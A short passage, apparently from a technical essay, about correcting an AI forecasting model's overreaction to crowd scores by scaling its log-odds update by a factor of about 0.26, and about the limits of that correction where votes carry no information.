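Shrinking the model's reaction to scores is easy to try. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a similar correction that gives each piece of evidence less than full weight. For the model in the first example, the right factor is 1 divided by 3.8, or 0.26. Multiplying the change in log odds by this factor turns a 4.6-fold change in odds into a 1.5-fold one. The system would have to run each question with and without the scores to measure the reaction. On a forum where votes are uninformative, the same factor would still leave a 1.5-fold change when there should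 be none.
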